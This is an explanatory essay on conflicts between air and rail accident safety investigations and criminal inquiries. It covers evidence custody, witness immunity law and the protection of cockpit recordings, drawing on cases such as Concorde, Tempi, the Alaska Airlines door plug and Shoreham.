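Flight recorders always go to the BEA. Both sides draw up a delivery report listing the items handed over. Whoever holds an item is responsible for it, and breaking a seal without permission carries criminal penalties. The judicial authority can authorise the BEA to open and replace a seal. It can also ask for a judicial police officer to attend the analysis and write a report on it. A magistrate can get a copy of the recordings, subject to the limits on using sensitive safety records in court.

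For tests that may alter or destroy evidence, the arrangement applies the two-week limit to both sides. A magistrate who wants such a test must first tell the BEA, which has 14 clear days to ask for the item. When the BEA wants the test, the magistrate has 14 clear days to accept, propose a joint analysis, ask for a suspension with reasons, or object to the task or the chosen expert. If the magistrate doesn't reply, that counts as acceptance. If the magistrate asks for a suspension or objects, the BEA may still go ahead, though the arrangement encourages both sides to negotiate.

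If the judicial authority asks for the return of an item the BEA holds, the BEA can finish its own tests first, within a reasonable time. The item goes back to the BEA when the judicial experts are done. Whichever side completes its investigation first passes its sealed items to the other.

Human remains stay with the judicial authority. The BEA may ask for an autopsy, but the magistrate may refuse. Its forensic pathologist may take blood or tissue for the safety investigation only if there is enough for both investigations. Otherwise, the judicial investigation comes first.

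If a magistrate and the BEA still disagree, they draw up a statement of the dispute and the resulting decisions. The BEA may send the statement to the European authorities, and the dispute can go to court if necessary. But nobody is responsible for settling it quickly while engineers wait.

The ministry can send prosecutors' offices directives based on the arrangement, but it accepts that these do not bind magistrates, particularly investigating magistrates. Because the EU regulation does bind them, a BEA investigator facing an uncooperative judge can most safely rely on the clauses that restate the regulation, such as the one on custody of the recorders.

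### The Concorde inquiry

Neither the regulation nor the arrangement existed when an Air France Concorde crashed at Gonesse, near Paris, on 25 July 2000, killing 113 people. During take-off, a tyre hit a metal strip from another aircraft. Debris struck the wing, a fuel tank ruptured, and the leaking fuel caught fire. The BEA stated in its final report, *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* (January 2002), that the site and the aircraft's parts had been "constantly under the control of the judicial authorities".

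Britain had helped design and build Concorde, so Annex 13 entitled its Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) to take part in the safety investigation. The AAIB appended a list of complaints to the BEA's report. Its investigators had severely restricted access to the crash site. They got only a very brief look at the metal strip and at a piece of the fuel tank that had fallen onto the runway, and they could not take part in examining most of the cockpit controls and instruments. The judicial authorities also spent six weeks withholding photographs of the runway surface that later proved valuable in working out what had happened there.

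The restrictions also applied to the AAIB's technical advisers, who represented the organisations that had designed the airframe, engines and equipment. The judicial authorities barred them from examining the engine bays and the mechanism for selecting landing gear positions, although Britain had the main airworthiness responsibility for such components. The authorities did offer the British team access to some examinations if it signed a confidentiality commitment to the judicial investigation. The AAIB refused because this would have restricted how it could use the evidence.

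According to FlightGlobal, Ken Smart, who headed the AAIB, said the judicial officers in the hangars were not specialists and did not know which parts might be significant. They waited until a technical investigator showed interest in an object, then registered it as potential evidence and took it away. Investigators could therefore lose access to an important part because they had shown interest in it. In November 2000, Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported that the main wreckage was still locked in a hangar at Le Bourget airport, awaiting reconstruction.

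The judges caused only part of the delay. The BEA attributed its slow work on the left side of the wreckage partly to asbestos. Investigators had handled the asbestos for several days without protective clothing because nobody had told them it was there.

The British and French authorities suspended Concorde's certificate of airworthiness at about the time the BEA and the AAIB issued their first safety recommendation, on 16 August, 22 days after the crash. The delays therefore did not keep the aircraft flying with a known danger. But the AAIB complained that having separate technical and judicial inquiries had "significantly slowed" the modifications that eventually let Concorde carry passengers again, according to The Independent's *French 'held up' inquiry into Concorde disaster*. FlightGlobal pointed out that grounding a small fleet had limited the risk. Authorities could not so easily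 ground a Boeing or Airbus model with thousands of aircraft in service, and passengers might go on flying in them while a judge held the evidence.

The restrictions probably did not change the main findings. Learmount, in *AAIB disputes procedures in French crash investigation*, reported that the two countries agreed on the fundamental causes. They disagreed about how the tank broke and what lit the fuel. The BEA thought a piece of tyre had hit the wing and sent a pressure wave through the fuel, which pushed out part of the tank's skin. The AAIB thought the evidence could not rule out a second mechanism, in which a small object pierced the tank. It also thought damaged electrical cables in the landing gear bay were the most probable source of ignition, while the BEA left more than one explanation open.

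The AAIB attributed the doubt about the tank to missing wreckage, since investigators could identify only two pieces of the lower skin. It did not blame the judges for the disagreements. More time to examine the piece from the runway might have helped, though nobody has shown that it would have settled the question. The BEA maintained that the judicial procedure had not prevented a full investigation, but regretted the difficulties its British colleagues had met.

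A foreign team would have a stronger legal claim today, under Article 11.

### The Flight Safety Foundation's protest

The problem came up again before the European Union changed its rules. On 26 February 2009 the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), a non-profit based in Virginia, protested that law enforcement authorities had seized vital evidence from two accidents before safety investigators could examine it. The accidents involved an XL Airways Airbus A320 that crashed off the coast of France on 27 November 2008 and a Cessna Citation in Rome on 7 February 2009.

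French authorities had returned some of the Airbus evidence only in the days before the protest, about three months after the crash. Italian authorities had not shared theirs after 19 days. The Foundation said that both countries' laws let the judicial investigation take the lead, and that their judicial authorities had historically withheld cockpit voice and flight data recorders.

The Foundation complained about delay but did not allege that either investigation would reach a wrong conclusion. It was also campaigning for laws that put safety investigations first, so it had an interest in presenting the seizures as harmful. The Airbus case was still worrying because airlines were flying thousands of other A320s that might have had the same fault.

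### The cleared site at Tempi

Important evidence from a Greek rail accident disappeared, although there was no dispute over who should hold it. On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on at Tempi, and an enormous fireball followed. The accident killed 57 people. European law required Greece to have an independent body to investigate rail accidents, but it had no functioning one at the time. Its new authority, EODASAAM, opened an investigation more than a year later, in March 2024, and published its findings in *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025).

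In the first hours, the judicial experts concentrated on Larissa station, checking the control panel and signalling equipment to find out why both trains were on the same track. They did not treat the crash site as a source of valuable evidence, and nobody properly mapped where each body and object lay. Bulldozers and cranes lifted and crushed the wreckage, and by 7 March crews had moved the remaining debris to a nearby field.

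A team of chemists collected the first soil and swab samples for chemical analysis 29 days after the crash. EODASAAM noted that this happened only after the victims' families had demanded it. By then, heavy machinery had dug up the ground, and crews had taken away the gravel.

Investigators also lost video that they could easily have copied. About 50 cameras along the route could have filmed the freight train and its cargo, and the footage was on 24 hard disks that nobody seized. The investigating judge asked for the footage late, the rail infrastructure company OSE was slow to reply, and the system recorded over the footage. OSE delivered six disks that were supposed to show the freight station in Thessaloniki, but they showed the passenger station. Three other videos of the train surfaced near the end of the judicial investigation, and experts were still checking whether they were authentic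 when EODASAAM published its report.

Medical examiners ran the standard test for carboxyhaemoglobin only on the five train drivers who died. This compound forms in the blood when someone breathes in carbon monoxide, so the test can help show whether a victim was still alive during a fire. The other victims can no longer be tested because all the blood and tissue samples were sent for destruction on 10 April. At least one person survived the collision and died in the fire. The post-mortem reports give burning as the cause of death for 29 people, but in most of those cases it is unclear whether the impact had already killed them. That makes it hard to judge how many lives more fire-resistant carriages could have saved.

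EODASAAM could still explain the collision despite these losses. The station master had set the passenger train's route by hand and left a pair of points (movable rails that switch trains between tracks) in the wrong position. EODASAAM also found that the station master had a heavy workload and a confusing control panel. Most of the evidence for this was at the station, where the experts had looked.

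The loss of evidence did affect the findings on the fireball, because prompt samples and video might have settled what caused it. EODASAAM could not determine the cause, although simulations and expert reports pointed to the "possible presence of a hitherto unknown fuel". The Press Project's *Tempe case* reported that a later expert thought an electric arc could plausibly have caused the fireball, without any illegal cargo. Christos Papadimitriou, who headed EODASAAM's railway sector, resigned in April 2025. According to The Press Project, Papadimitriou wrote in the resignation letter that the report was largely solid but that the fireball needed more investigation. Proto Thema reported that EODASAAM's board promised a supplementary report if a new university study reached different conclusions.

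It is still unclear who decided to clear the site. Police told EODASAAM that the investigating judge had orally approved ending the search for remains and moving the wreckage. Nobody reported seeing the judge at the site in the first 24 hours. A rule like Article 13, which applies only to aviation, might not have helped much. It lets the authorities in control of a site allow wreckage to be moved, and requires them to consult safety investigators only when possible. EODASAAM mainly blamed a general lack of knowledge about how to investigate such an accident, and the absence of a working safety body was a crucial part of that.

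The Greek government has consistently denied any cover-up or mishandling of the investigation, according to NPR (2025). But in September 2026, News.gr's *Σιδηροδρομικό δυστύχημα στα Τέμπη* (2026) reported that five people would stand trial over the alteration of the site. One is Christos Triantopoulos, a former deputy minister charged with breach of duty. He denies ordering the work, according to Simits's *Tempi trial* (2026). The clearance seems to have harmed the criminal inquiry too. News.gr's *Τραγωδία στα Τέμπη* (2026) reported the Supreme Court's view that it had made essential evidence harder to collect.

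## Who questions witnesses first, and how their answers may be used

The first interview with a mechanic can affect the second. Questions can alter what the mechanic remembers, and if the first interviewer mentions possible charges, the mechanic may refuse to talk to the second interviewer. Flight recordings don't present this problem, because two laboratories can study copies of the same recording.

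In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed that the wording of a question can change what a witness remembers. They showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later they asked whether the students had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had heard "smashed into", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". A mechanic has more reason to remember the details of a job done by hand than students have to remember a film, and a careful early interview can help a witness retain details. But the first interviewer may also change the witness's memory before the second interviewer hears it.

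Witnesses also influence each other. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, keeps subpoenaed witnesses apart unless the official taking their testimony allows otherwise (*Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of Counsel*, in the eCFR, the online edition of U.S. federal regulations).

Prosecutors also have reasons to question witnesses first. In *The Safety Investigation and the Investigation of the Judicial Authorities*, the Italian public prosecutor Ferro (2016) listed early questioning by safety investigators among the things that could irreparably harm a criminal case. Ferro also thought that gathering information to prevent accidents was incompatible with Italy's guarantees against self-incrimination. When a witness starts to confess to an offence, Italian criminal procedure requires the questioner to stop and warn the witness to get a lawyer,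 whereas a safety investigator would want the witness to keep talking.

Safety investigators mostly worry that witnesses will refuse to talk. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) warns that if information people volunteer in interviews is used for other purposes, such information becomes harder to get in future. After the Bellingham pipeline explosion, for example, witnesses refused NTSB interviews once a criminal investigation had begun.

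Legal systems handle witness questioning in three main ways. They can let the witness refuse to answer, compel an answer but bar its use against the witness, or compel an answer and keep it confidential, with some exceptions.

### Voluntary interviews at the NTSB

The NTSB normally starts by asking for an interview. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, it has the right to interview witnesses it considers relevant before other federal agencies do, unless the special procedure for suspected crimes applies.

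The witness may bring one representative, who may be a lawyer. The representative can advise the witness but may not add to the testimony or argue for the employer's interests, and investigators may remove a representative who keeps interrupting. Several industry and labour groups wanted the NTSB to allow two representatives, so that a worker could have one from the company and one from the union. The NTSB refused in *Investigation Procedures* (2017), saying that the representative is there to advise the individual and that two might give conflicting advice.

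*Preparing for NTSB Investigative Interviews*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that a company asking to send its own lawyer will probably be refused, because the choice belongs to the witness. The company can still offer its lawyer to the worker, but a worker sitting beside that lawyer may find it hard to say that a manager ordered a shortcut. The Chemical Safety Board is stricter. According to the eCFR, its voluntary witnesses have no right to a lawyer, and any lawyer the board admits needs its consent to represent more than one witness.

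An NTSB interview carries legal risks even though the witness usually takes no oath. Knowingly lying to a federal investigator is a crime. Holland & Knight warns that a truthful answer may also be used in a criminal prosecution or a civil lawsuit, since no privilege protects it. A witness with a valid reason to fear prosecution may therefore rely on the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which says nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case.

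The NTSB can issue a subpoena, a legal order to attend, but the witness can still claim the privilege against self-incrimination. To overcome it, the NTSB needs an immunity order. The U.S. Code lets the NTSB issue one if the testimony may be necessary to the public interest, the witness has refused to answer or is likely to, and the Attorney General approves. The Justice Department can therefore block an immunized safety interview to protect its own case.

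Publicity may also discourage witnesses from speaking. The NTSB usually posts transcripts or summaries of interviews online under the witness's name. When the NTSB revised its rules, Boeing objected that Annex 13 restricts the release of witness statements. The NTSB replied that American law requires it to report the facts of every civil aviation accident publicly, and that it had formally notified ICAO that it departs from the annex on this point. It kept the option of withholding names.

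### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Several passengers were injured. Boeing workers had removed the plug at the factory and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The NTSB wanted to know who had done the work and what instructions they had followed.

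Two months later, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had not provided all the records the agency had requested. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Boeing*, Boeing had also not identified the team that worked on the doors or given investigators access to its members. Boeing then supplied a list of the team's members.

A week after the hearing, Homendy wrote to the committee that the NTSB still did not know who had opened the plug. She had asked Boeing's chief executive for the names, and he had replied that Boeing had no record of the work. She also worried that the attention to front-line workers' names would discourage Boeing's employees from giving the NTSB information. She told her staff to use the agency's powers to protect the identities of workers who came forward.

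That month, news organisations reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation. AVweb's *NTSB Chair Not Pleased With Boeing's Cooperation On Door Plug Probe* suggested that the investigation might be keeping employees from cooperating fully. That is plausible, but in her letter Homendy expressed concern about the focus on names and did not describe anyone who had refused an interview for fear of prosecution. Workers might equally have feared their employer, their colleagues or the press. The NTSB did interview Boeing workers, and in August 2024 it published transcripts in which some described pressure to work too fast.

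An immunity order might have reassured a worker about prosecution, but the NTSB still would not have known whom to interview. Investigators depended on Boeing to identify the workers, and Boeing had no record of the job.

### What courts allow investigators to compel

Courts have limited how prosecutors may use answers that the state forced someone to give. Two of the main decisions come from the U.S. Supreme Court and one from the European Court of Human Rights.

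*Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) concerned police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. Investigators told them they could refuse to answer questions but would lose their jobs if they refused. The officers answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the threat of dismissal had coerced the answers. The decision protects public employees threatened by the government, but it generally does not protect an airline mechanic whose private employer threatens dismissal for refusing to answer, unless the government was behind the threat.

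*Kastigar v. United States* (1972) held that the government can compel a witness to testify without promising never to prosecute the witness for the crime, but it must grant both use immunity and derivative-use immunity. Use immunity bars prosecutors from using a compelled statement against the person who made it. Derivative-use immunity extends the bar to evidence that investigators found through the statement.

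Prosecutors may still bring a case based on independent evidence, but they may not use the testimony even as a lead, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *United States v. Poindexter* (1989). They must also prove where their evidence came from. *United States v. De Diego* (on OpenJurist), quoting *Kastigar*, calls this a "heavy burden".

*Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) arose from the drinks company Guinness's takeover of a rival. Government inspectors questioned Guinness's former chief executive, Ernest Saunders, who risked up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors later read the transcripts to a jury over three days. The European court held that this had denied Saunders a fair trial. It did not object to the questioning itself, and it allowed the use of evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized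 under a warrant or a blood sample. Unlike *Kastigar*, the judgment did not set a general bar on evidence found through compelled answers.

These decisions restrict how a prosecutor can use the answers a witness is compelled to give a safety investigator, but none of them prevents the investigator from demanding the truth. A country that wants compulsory safety interviews therefore has to decide how far that restriction should go.

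### Australia: compelled answers with immunity

Australia compels witnesses to answer and gives them broad immunity. Under the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003*, the ATSB can send someone a written notice requiring them to attend at a reasonable time and answer questions, on oath if it wishes. Refusing is an offence punishable by a fine, and under section 47 fear of self-incrimination is no excuse.

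In return, section 47 makes an individual's answer inadmissible against that person in any civil or criminal proceedings. The same goes for any information or thing that investigators obtained "as a direct or indirect result" of the answer. The only exception is criminal proceedings over a false answer.

Suppose a mechanic tells the ATSB that nobody checked how tightly the bolts were fastened, and that a tool log in a hangar office proves it. Prosecutors cannot use the admission against the mechanic, nor can they use the log if investigators found it only because of the admission. But if police had already copied the log on the day of the accident, prosecutors can still use that copy, because it did not result from the admission.

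Derivative-use protection matters to witnesses because a prosecutor can benefit from an answer without reading it to a jury. At an Australian inquest, two witnesses asked to be excused from testifying while a workplace safety regulator was conducting a criminal investigation. According to Barry Nilsson's *Self-incrimination privilege in Coronial Inquests, not an automatic right to silence*, they argued that their evidence would help investigators and prosecutors work out the details of charges. A promise covering only their exact words would not have met that objection.

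The American immunity statute bars the use of testimony given under it only in criminal cases. Section 47 also prevents an Australian pilot's answer from supporting a claim for damages against the pilot. But section 47 does not say who must prove whether evidence came from an answer. If the accused had to prove this, the protection could be hard to use, because only the investigators know how they found the evidence.

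### Canada: compelled and confidential

The *Canadian Transportation Accident Investigation and Safety Board Act* (1989) lets investigators from Canada's Transportation Safety Board require a statement, under oath if necessary, from anyone they reasonably believe has relevant information. A person who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or punished by a court as if for contempt.

The Act makes the statement privileged, along with the identity of the person who made it. Nobody may knowingly pass it on unless the Act allows it or the person consents in writing. The board may use the statement as it considers necessary for transport safety. It must give the statement to a coroner who requests it for an investigation, and a court can order disclosure after weighing the privilege against the needs of justice. The provision's heading still mentions access by "peace officers", but Parliament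 repealed the paragraph on them in 1998.

Even if a statement is disclosed, section 30(7) bars its use against the witness in "any legal or other proceedings". The exceptions are prosecutions for perjury, for giving contradictory evidence, and for offences under section 35, which include knowingly giving an investigator false information.

Section 30(7) grants use immunity but, unlike Australia's section 47, does not mention evidence found through the statement. The Supreme Court of Canada partly filled this gap in *R. v. S. (R.J.)* (1995), which held that a trial judge can exclude evidence that the prosecution could not have obtained without a witness's compelled testimony. When deciding how much to say, the mechanic cannot know whether a judge would exclude the tool log. A judge could exclude it if it was hidden somewhere nobody would have looked, but would probably admit it if police were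 going to search the office anyway.

The Act also does not guarantee that the board will question witnesses first. The board's needs take precedence when they conflict with those of other government departments, but the Government of Canada expressly exempted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police from that rule. A police officer could interview the mechanic before the safety investigator arrived. The officer could not compel an answer, but the safety investigator could, even if the mechanic had just followed a lawyer's advice to stay silent with the police.

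### How immunized testimony undid the North prosecution

Giving witnesses immunity makes it harder to prosecute them later, as American prosecutors discovered after the Iran-Contra affair. In the mid-1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress wanted the facts quickly, so in July 1987 it compelled Oliver North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, to testify under immunity on national television. Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel appointed to prosecute crimes in the affair, was already investigating North.

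Walsh's staff avoided the testimony as best they could. The trial judge denied North's request for a full hearing on whether the testimony had influenced the witnesses. On 4 May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve charges, according to *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993), a summary of the prosecution's results.

In July 1990, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit threw out Oliver North's three convictions (*United States of America v. Oliver L. North*, 1990). Several prosecution witnesses had watched North testify. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had changed his own testimony to Congress after hearing North's, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Oliver L. North*. The jury might have heard North's testimony indirectly, through a witness whose memory it had changed, even if no prosecutor had heard any of it.

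When the D.C. Circuit reconsidered the case, it rejected Walsh's argument that evidence gathered by prosecutors who had not been exposed to what North had said must have come from independent sources. The trial judge had to examine each witness's testimony, if necessary line by line. For each witness, prosecutors had to show that, more likely than not, neither the witness nor the questioner had made any use of what North had said. They could do so by proving that the witness had never been exposed to it, or that they had recorded everything in the witness's testimony before the exposure. The judges later said they had not meant to require such advance recording.

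At the hearing in September 1991, McFarlane said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and Walsh asked the judge to dismiss the case. In *United States v. M Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit also reversed all five convictions of John Poindexter, North's former superior, because prosecutors had not shown that they made no use of his compelled testimony.

North's testimony was an extreme case, since few safety interviews attract a national television audience. But accident witnesses often work together and read about the investigation. If the NTSB posted an immunized interview online, the other witnesses could read it before a trial. Confidentiality therefore helps prosecutors as well as the person interviewed.

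Compelled statements can delay a prosecution for years even when they are not broadcast. In September 2007, Blackwater security guards working for the U.S. State Department shot and killed civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. Department investigators required the guards to give statements. After prosecutors charged five of them, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia spent three weeks hearing 25 witnesses, including the whole prosecution team, to find out whether anyone had used those statements. The D.C. Circuit recounted in 2011 that the judge had found much of the evidence tainted by the statements, including testimony from other guards and Iraqi witnesses, one guard's journal and some physical evidence.

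The judge dismissed the charges, but the appeals court revived the case because the judge had not separated tainted from untainted evidence carefully enough. A jury convicted four guards in October 2014, seven years after the shootings. Prosecutors can still win a case after witnesses have been compelled to give statements, but they may have to spend years proving that their evidence did not come from those statements.

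### Sealing the prosecution's evidence first

Prosecutors can reduce the danger by recording what they know before the immunized interview starts. Walsh's staff called this "canning". The independent counsel's office says, in an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, that it sped up the parts of its investigation that Congress was most likely to cover, recorded potential witnesses' statements before the immunized testimony became public, and shielded its staff from that testimony. The National Archives holds sealed "canned material" that the office deposited with the court clerk under an order of 10 April 1987, three months before North testified.

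After an air accident, the same method could work as follows.

1. Police copy the maintenance records, messages and access logs, and lodge a dated copy with a court.
2. They interview people who are willing to talk, record what each one says, and seal the recordings.
3. Safety investigators then compel the mechanic to answer, under immunity.
4. The safety team keeps the answer away from the prosecutors, the police on the criminal case and the other witnesses.

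If the mechanic later stands trial, prosecutors can open the sealed file and show that they already had the tool log. They can also compare what each witness says in court with the earlier recording. Without that recording, they would have to prove that a colleague's memory had not changed since the colleague read or heard about the mechanic's account.

Sealing protects only the evidence prosecutors have found by the time they seal it. If they realise six months later that a supplier's invoice matters, they still have to prove that the compelled answer did not lead them to it. The D.C. Court of Appeals described a case in which the trial judge had to consider whether immunized testimony had refreshed witnesses' memories, focused the investigation, or helped prosecutors interpret evidence, plan cross-examination or decide to refuse a plea bargain. Sealed documents cannot settle all of these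 questions, and Walsh's case against North failed despite the canning.

Time is the bigger difficulty. Walsh had several months before North testified, whereas a safety investigator may need an answer from the mechanic before other aircraft of the same type take off the next morning. Police can copy computer records within hours, but interviewing a whole maintenance shift takes longer. It would make sense to give police a fixed period to question witnesses first, perhaps two or three days, and to let safety investigators start sooner if other people are in danger. Some prosecutions might fail as a result, but that is a smaller loss than another crash.

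### Why the employer need not share the immunity

Section 47 protects an answer only "if the person is an individual", so it gives an Australian airline no immunity. American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege. This may look unfair, since a mechanic and the airline might both face charges over the same bolt.

Witnesses are given immunity because a frightened person can withhold information that investigators cannot get elsewhere. Much of a company's information is in records that investigators can demand or seize. The rest is in the memories of its employees, who can speak more freely once they themselves are safe from prosecution. If their answers also gave the company immunity, a guilty airline would have a strong incentive to send its managers to confess to the safety investigators as soon as possible.

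A worker may also be less candid if the company remains exposed, because the company may choose the worker's lawyer, pay the legal fees and decide on the next promotion. Section 47 applies to civil and criminal proceedings and does not mention dismissal by an employer. Canada's phrase "legal or other proceedings" may cover more, though the Act names disciplinary proceedings in its rule on cockpit recordings but not in section 30(7). Investigators can reduce the pressure by insisting on a lawyer who does not work for the company and by keeping the worker's name confidential, as Homendy tried to do at Boeing.

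Giving an individual immunity does not automatically allow prosecutors to use that person's statement against the employer. Confidentiality rules may keep the statement out of court, and prosecutors may have to build their case against the company from its own records. The distinction between individual and employer matters less in a very small firm, where the owner may be the only mechanic and bears the loss if the company is fined.

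The distinction matters most in a large company, where the person who made the mistake often did not create the conditions for it. In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the door-plug accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

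## When safety records reach prosecutors and courts

Talking to safety investigators before the police does little to protect a mechanic if prosecutors can read the interview a month later. Even with immunity, the mechanic's answers could still reach an employer, a victim's lawyer or a newspaper. Aviation rules therefore keep much of a safety investigator's file closed unless the balancing test favours release. Anyone can read the published report, but countries disagree about whether a court may rely on it.

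### The protected records

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 lists the protected records. Article 14 of the European Union's Regulation 996/2010 has a similar but longer list, which Britain kept after leaving the Union.

| Record | Annex 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cockpit voice and image recordings, and their transcripts** | Protected whoever holds them | Protected |
| **Statements to safety investigators** | Protected in the investigators' custody or control | Protected, along with records that reveal who gave evidence |
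| **Medical and private information** | Protected in the investigators' custody or control | Protected if particularly sensitive and personal |
| **Investigators' analysis and opinions** | Protected in the investigators' custody or control | Protected, along with notes and drafts |
| **Draft reports** | Draft final report protected in the investigators' custody or control | Drafts of preliminary reports, final reports and interim statements protected |
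| **Communications between people operating the aircraft** | Protected in the investigators' custody or control | Protected, but usable for other work to improve aviation safety |
| **Air traffic control recordings** | Protected in the investigators' custody or control | Voice recordings inside control units protected; other recordings usable for other aviation safety work |
| **Information from foreign investigators** | Not listed separately | Protected if the foreign authority asks |
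| **Flight data recordings** | Not listed, though investigators' analysis of them is | Usable for safety investigation, airworthiness and maintenance; otherwise only with identities removed or under secure procedures |

ICAO explains that Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings from the moment of the accident, whoever holds them, because they are so sensitive and so useful to investigators. The annex protects most other listed records only while the safety authority holds or controls them. Police can therefore ask the air traffic control provider for its own recording, or a doctor for a pilot's medical file, under the ordinary law that applies. ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies where possible, so that the originals stay available to everyone else. After an AI incident, police could likewise get the logs from the developer instead of seeking the safety investigators' copies.

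Wreckage and maintenance logs are on neither list. By contrast, Annex 13 bars states from releasing cockpit sound or images to the public, though the final report may include a transcript where it is relevant to the analysis.

### How the balancing test works

Each state chooses who applies the balancing test, and may choose different authorities for different requests. A court might decide when a prosecutor asks, and an administrative body when a journalist does. A legislature can also do the weighing once, for a whole category of records, and write the result into law. In England and Wales only the High Court can order release, whereas in Canada either a court or a coroner can release a cockpit recording. (A coroner is an official who investigates unexplained or violent deaths.)

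Suppose a prosecutor wants a mechanic's statement to safety investigators that nobody had checked the bolts. ICAO's manual breaks the decision about whether to release it into five steps.

1. The authority identifies the public interest behind the request, which here is the administration of justice. Public curiosity would generally not be enough.
2. It confirms that the statement is a protected record.
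3. It sends the prosecutor to the original source if there is one. Police could interview the mechanic themselves.
4. It asks whether the case turns on a disputed fact that nobody can establish without the statement. If the defence accepts that nobody checked the bolts, the request should fail at this point.
5. It weighs the benefit of release against the likely harm to this investigation and future ones.

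Appendix 2 to Annex 13 lists nine factors for the last step. Several concern the record: why it was created, how sensitive it is, and whether the authority can summarise it or remove names. Others concern the request, such as how the applicant intends to use the record, whether safeguards would stop it from spreading further, and whether someone needs it urgently to prevent a serious risk to life. The authority must also consider whether release would harm anyone's interests and whether the person concerned has agreed to it.

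The remaining factor is whether the record reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. This follows the principle of just culture, but it also means that a mechanic who admits to something very serious has a weaker claim to secrecy than one who answers vaguely, so a well-advised witness will see a reason to be vague.

Anyone who wants the record has to make the case for its release, because Annex 13 makes secrecy the default. Article 14 also limits any release to the data "strictly necessary" for the purpose. The applicant usually does not know exactly what the record contains, and so has to argue from what the safety report reveals about it.

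### Norfolk: a coroner without the power to decide

In March 2014 four men died in a helicopter accident, and the Senior Coroner for Norfolk, in eastern England, was responsible for the inquests. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, published its report in October 2015. UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations* recounts that the coroner then demanded the cockpit voice and flight data recording, or a transcript, for the inquests. The AAIB did not comply, and she twice fined its chief inspector £100.

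The government challenged the coroner in the High Court, which quashed the demands and the fines in September 2016, according to New Law Journal's *Coroner* (2016). The coroner had relied on a 2009 act that lets coroners require people to produce documents. The judges held that its general wording did not override the specific rules on air accidents, under which only the High Court can order release. Mr Justice Singh thought it would be surprising if Parliament had meant to give such a power to "a relatively lower judicial office".

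The court therefore never weighed the value of the Norfolk recording, but it did tell coroners to stop repeating the work of safety investigators. A coroner should accept the findings of an AAIB investigation as the evidence of what caused the crash, unless there is credible evidence that the investigation is "incomplete, flawed or deficient". Temple Garden Chambers' *Divisional Court gives definitive ruling on Air Accident Investigation Branch disclosure regime* (2016) notes that the ruling also matters for Britain's marine and rail investigators, whose records are covered by similar rules.

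### Shoreham: the film but not the interviews

The same two judges applied the full test in a case they heard alongside the Norfolk one. On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter, a jet about 60 years old, crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived with serious injuries. The aircraft had no flight recorder, but it had two cameras in the cockpit.

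Sussex police asked the High Court for Hill's statements to the AAIB, the cockpit film, and the results of tests carried out after the crash. This seems to have been the first application of its type in England and Wales. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the judges gave them only the film.

Singh thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release a statement made to the AAIB. He reasoned that release would make pilots less candid and harm future investigations. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel answers and had no clear practice of cautioning interviewees, which police must do. The police were free to question Hill under their own rules, and Singh understood that they already had.

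The film was different because it recorded the flight as it happened, which no later interview could do. Singh also thought the police would do little harm by using it, because Hill had fitted the cameras for leisure and private commercial reasons, apparently to supply film for a broadcast. Pilots like him would go on fitting them whatever the court decided.

The police dropped their request for the AAIB's speed calculations, which the AAIB was going to publish anyway. The court refused to release reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition, and gave its reasons in a confidential annex.

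The court let the police show the film only to their experts, prosecutors, Hill, any other defendants, and the defendants' lawyers. The police had to return it when the criminal proceedings ended. Police and prosecutors found these limits hard to keep to. Hill went on trial for gross negligence manslaughter in January 2019, and they realised only after the trial had begun that they needed further permission to use the film there. The trial judge, Mr Justice Edis, had to deal with a series of urgent applications. The jury saw the film and acquitted Hill in March 2019. The police then returned the film but kept copies, which they later admitted was a serious breach of the order.

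The film came before the High Court again when the coroner for the Shoreham deaths asked for it, after a doctor had suggested that reduced blood flow to the brain might have impaired Hill's thinking. Hill wanted the film released, the bereaved families who took part in the case supported the coroner, and a jury had already watched it in open court. The judges still refused, in *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022), because they saw no benefit in releasing the film that could be weighed against the harm. The doctor was a children's cancer specialist and a friend of Hill's, with no expertise in aviation medicine. The AAIB had already looked into impairment twice and found no evidence of it, although it had not ruled it out.

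The two courts also disagreed about the harm. The 2016 court doubted that releasing this film would deter anyone from fitting a camera. The 2022 court accepted that release could discourage pilots from fitting cameras voluntarily and hold back international efforts to make them compulsory. The requests differed, since a coroner might have had to share the film with many more people than the police did. But the courts also predicted pilots' reactions differently, and neither had figures to support its prediction.

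### Halifax: a recording that filled a gap

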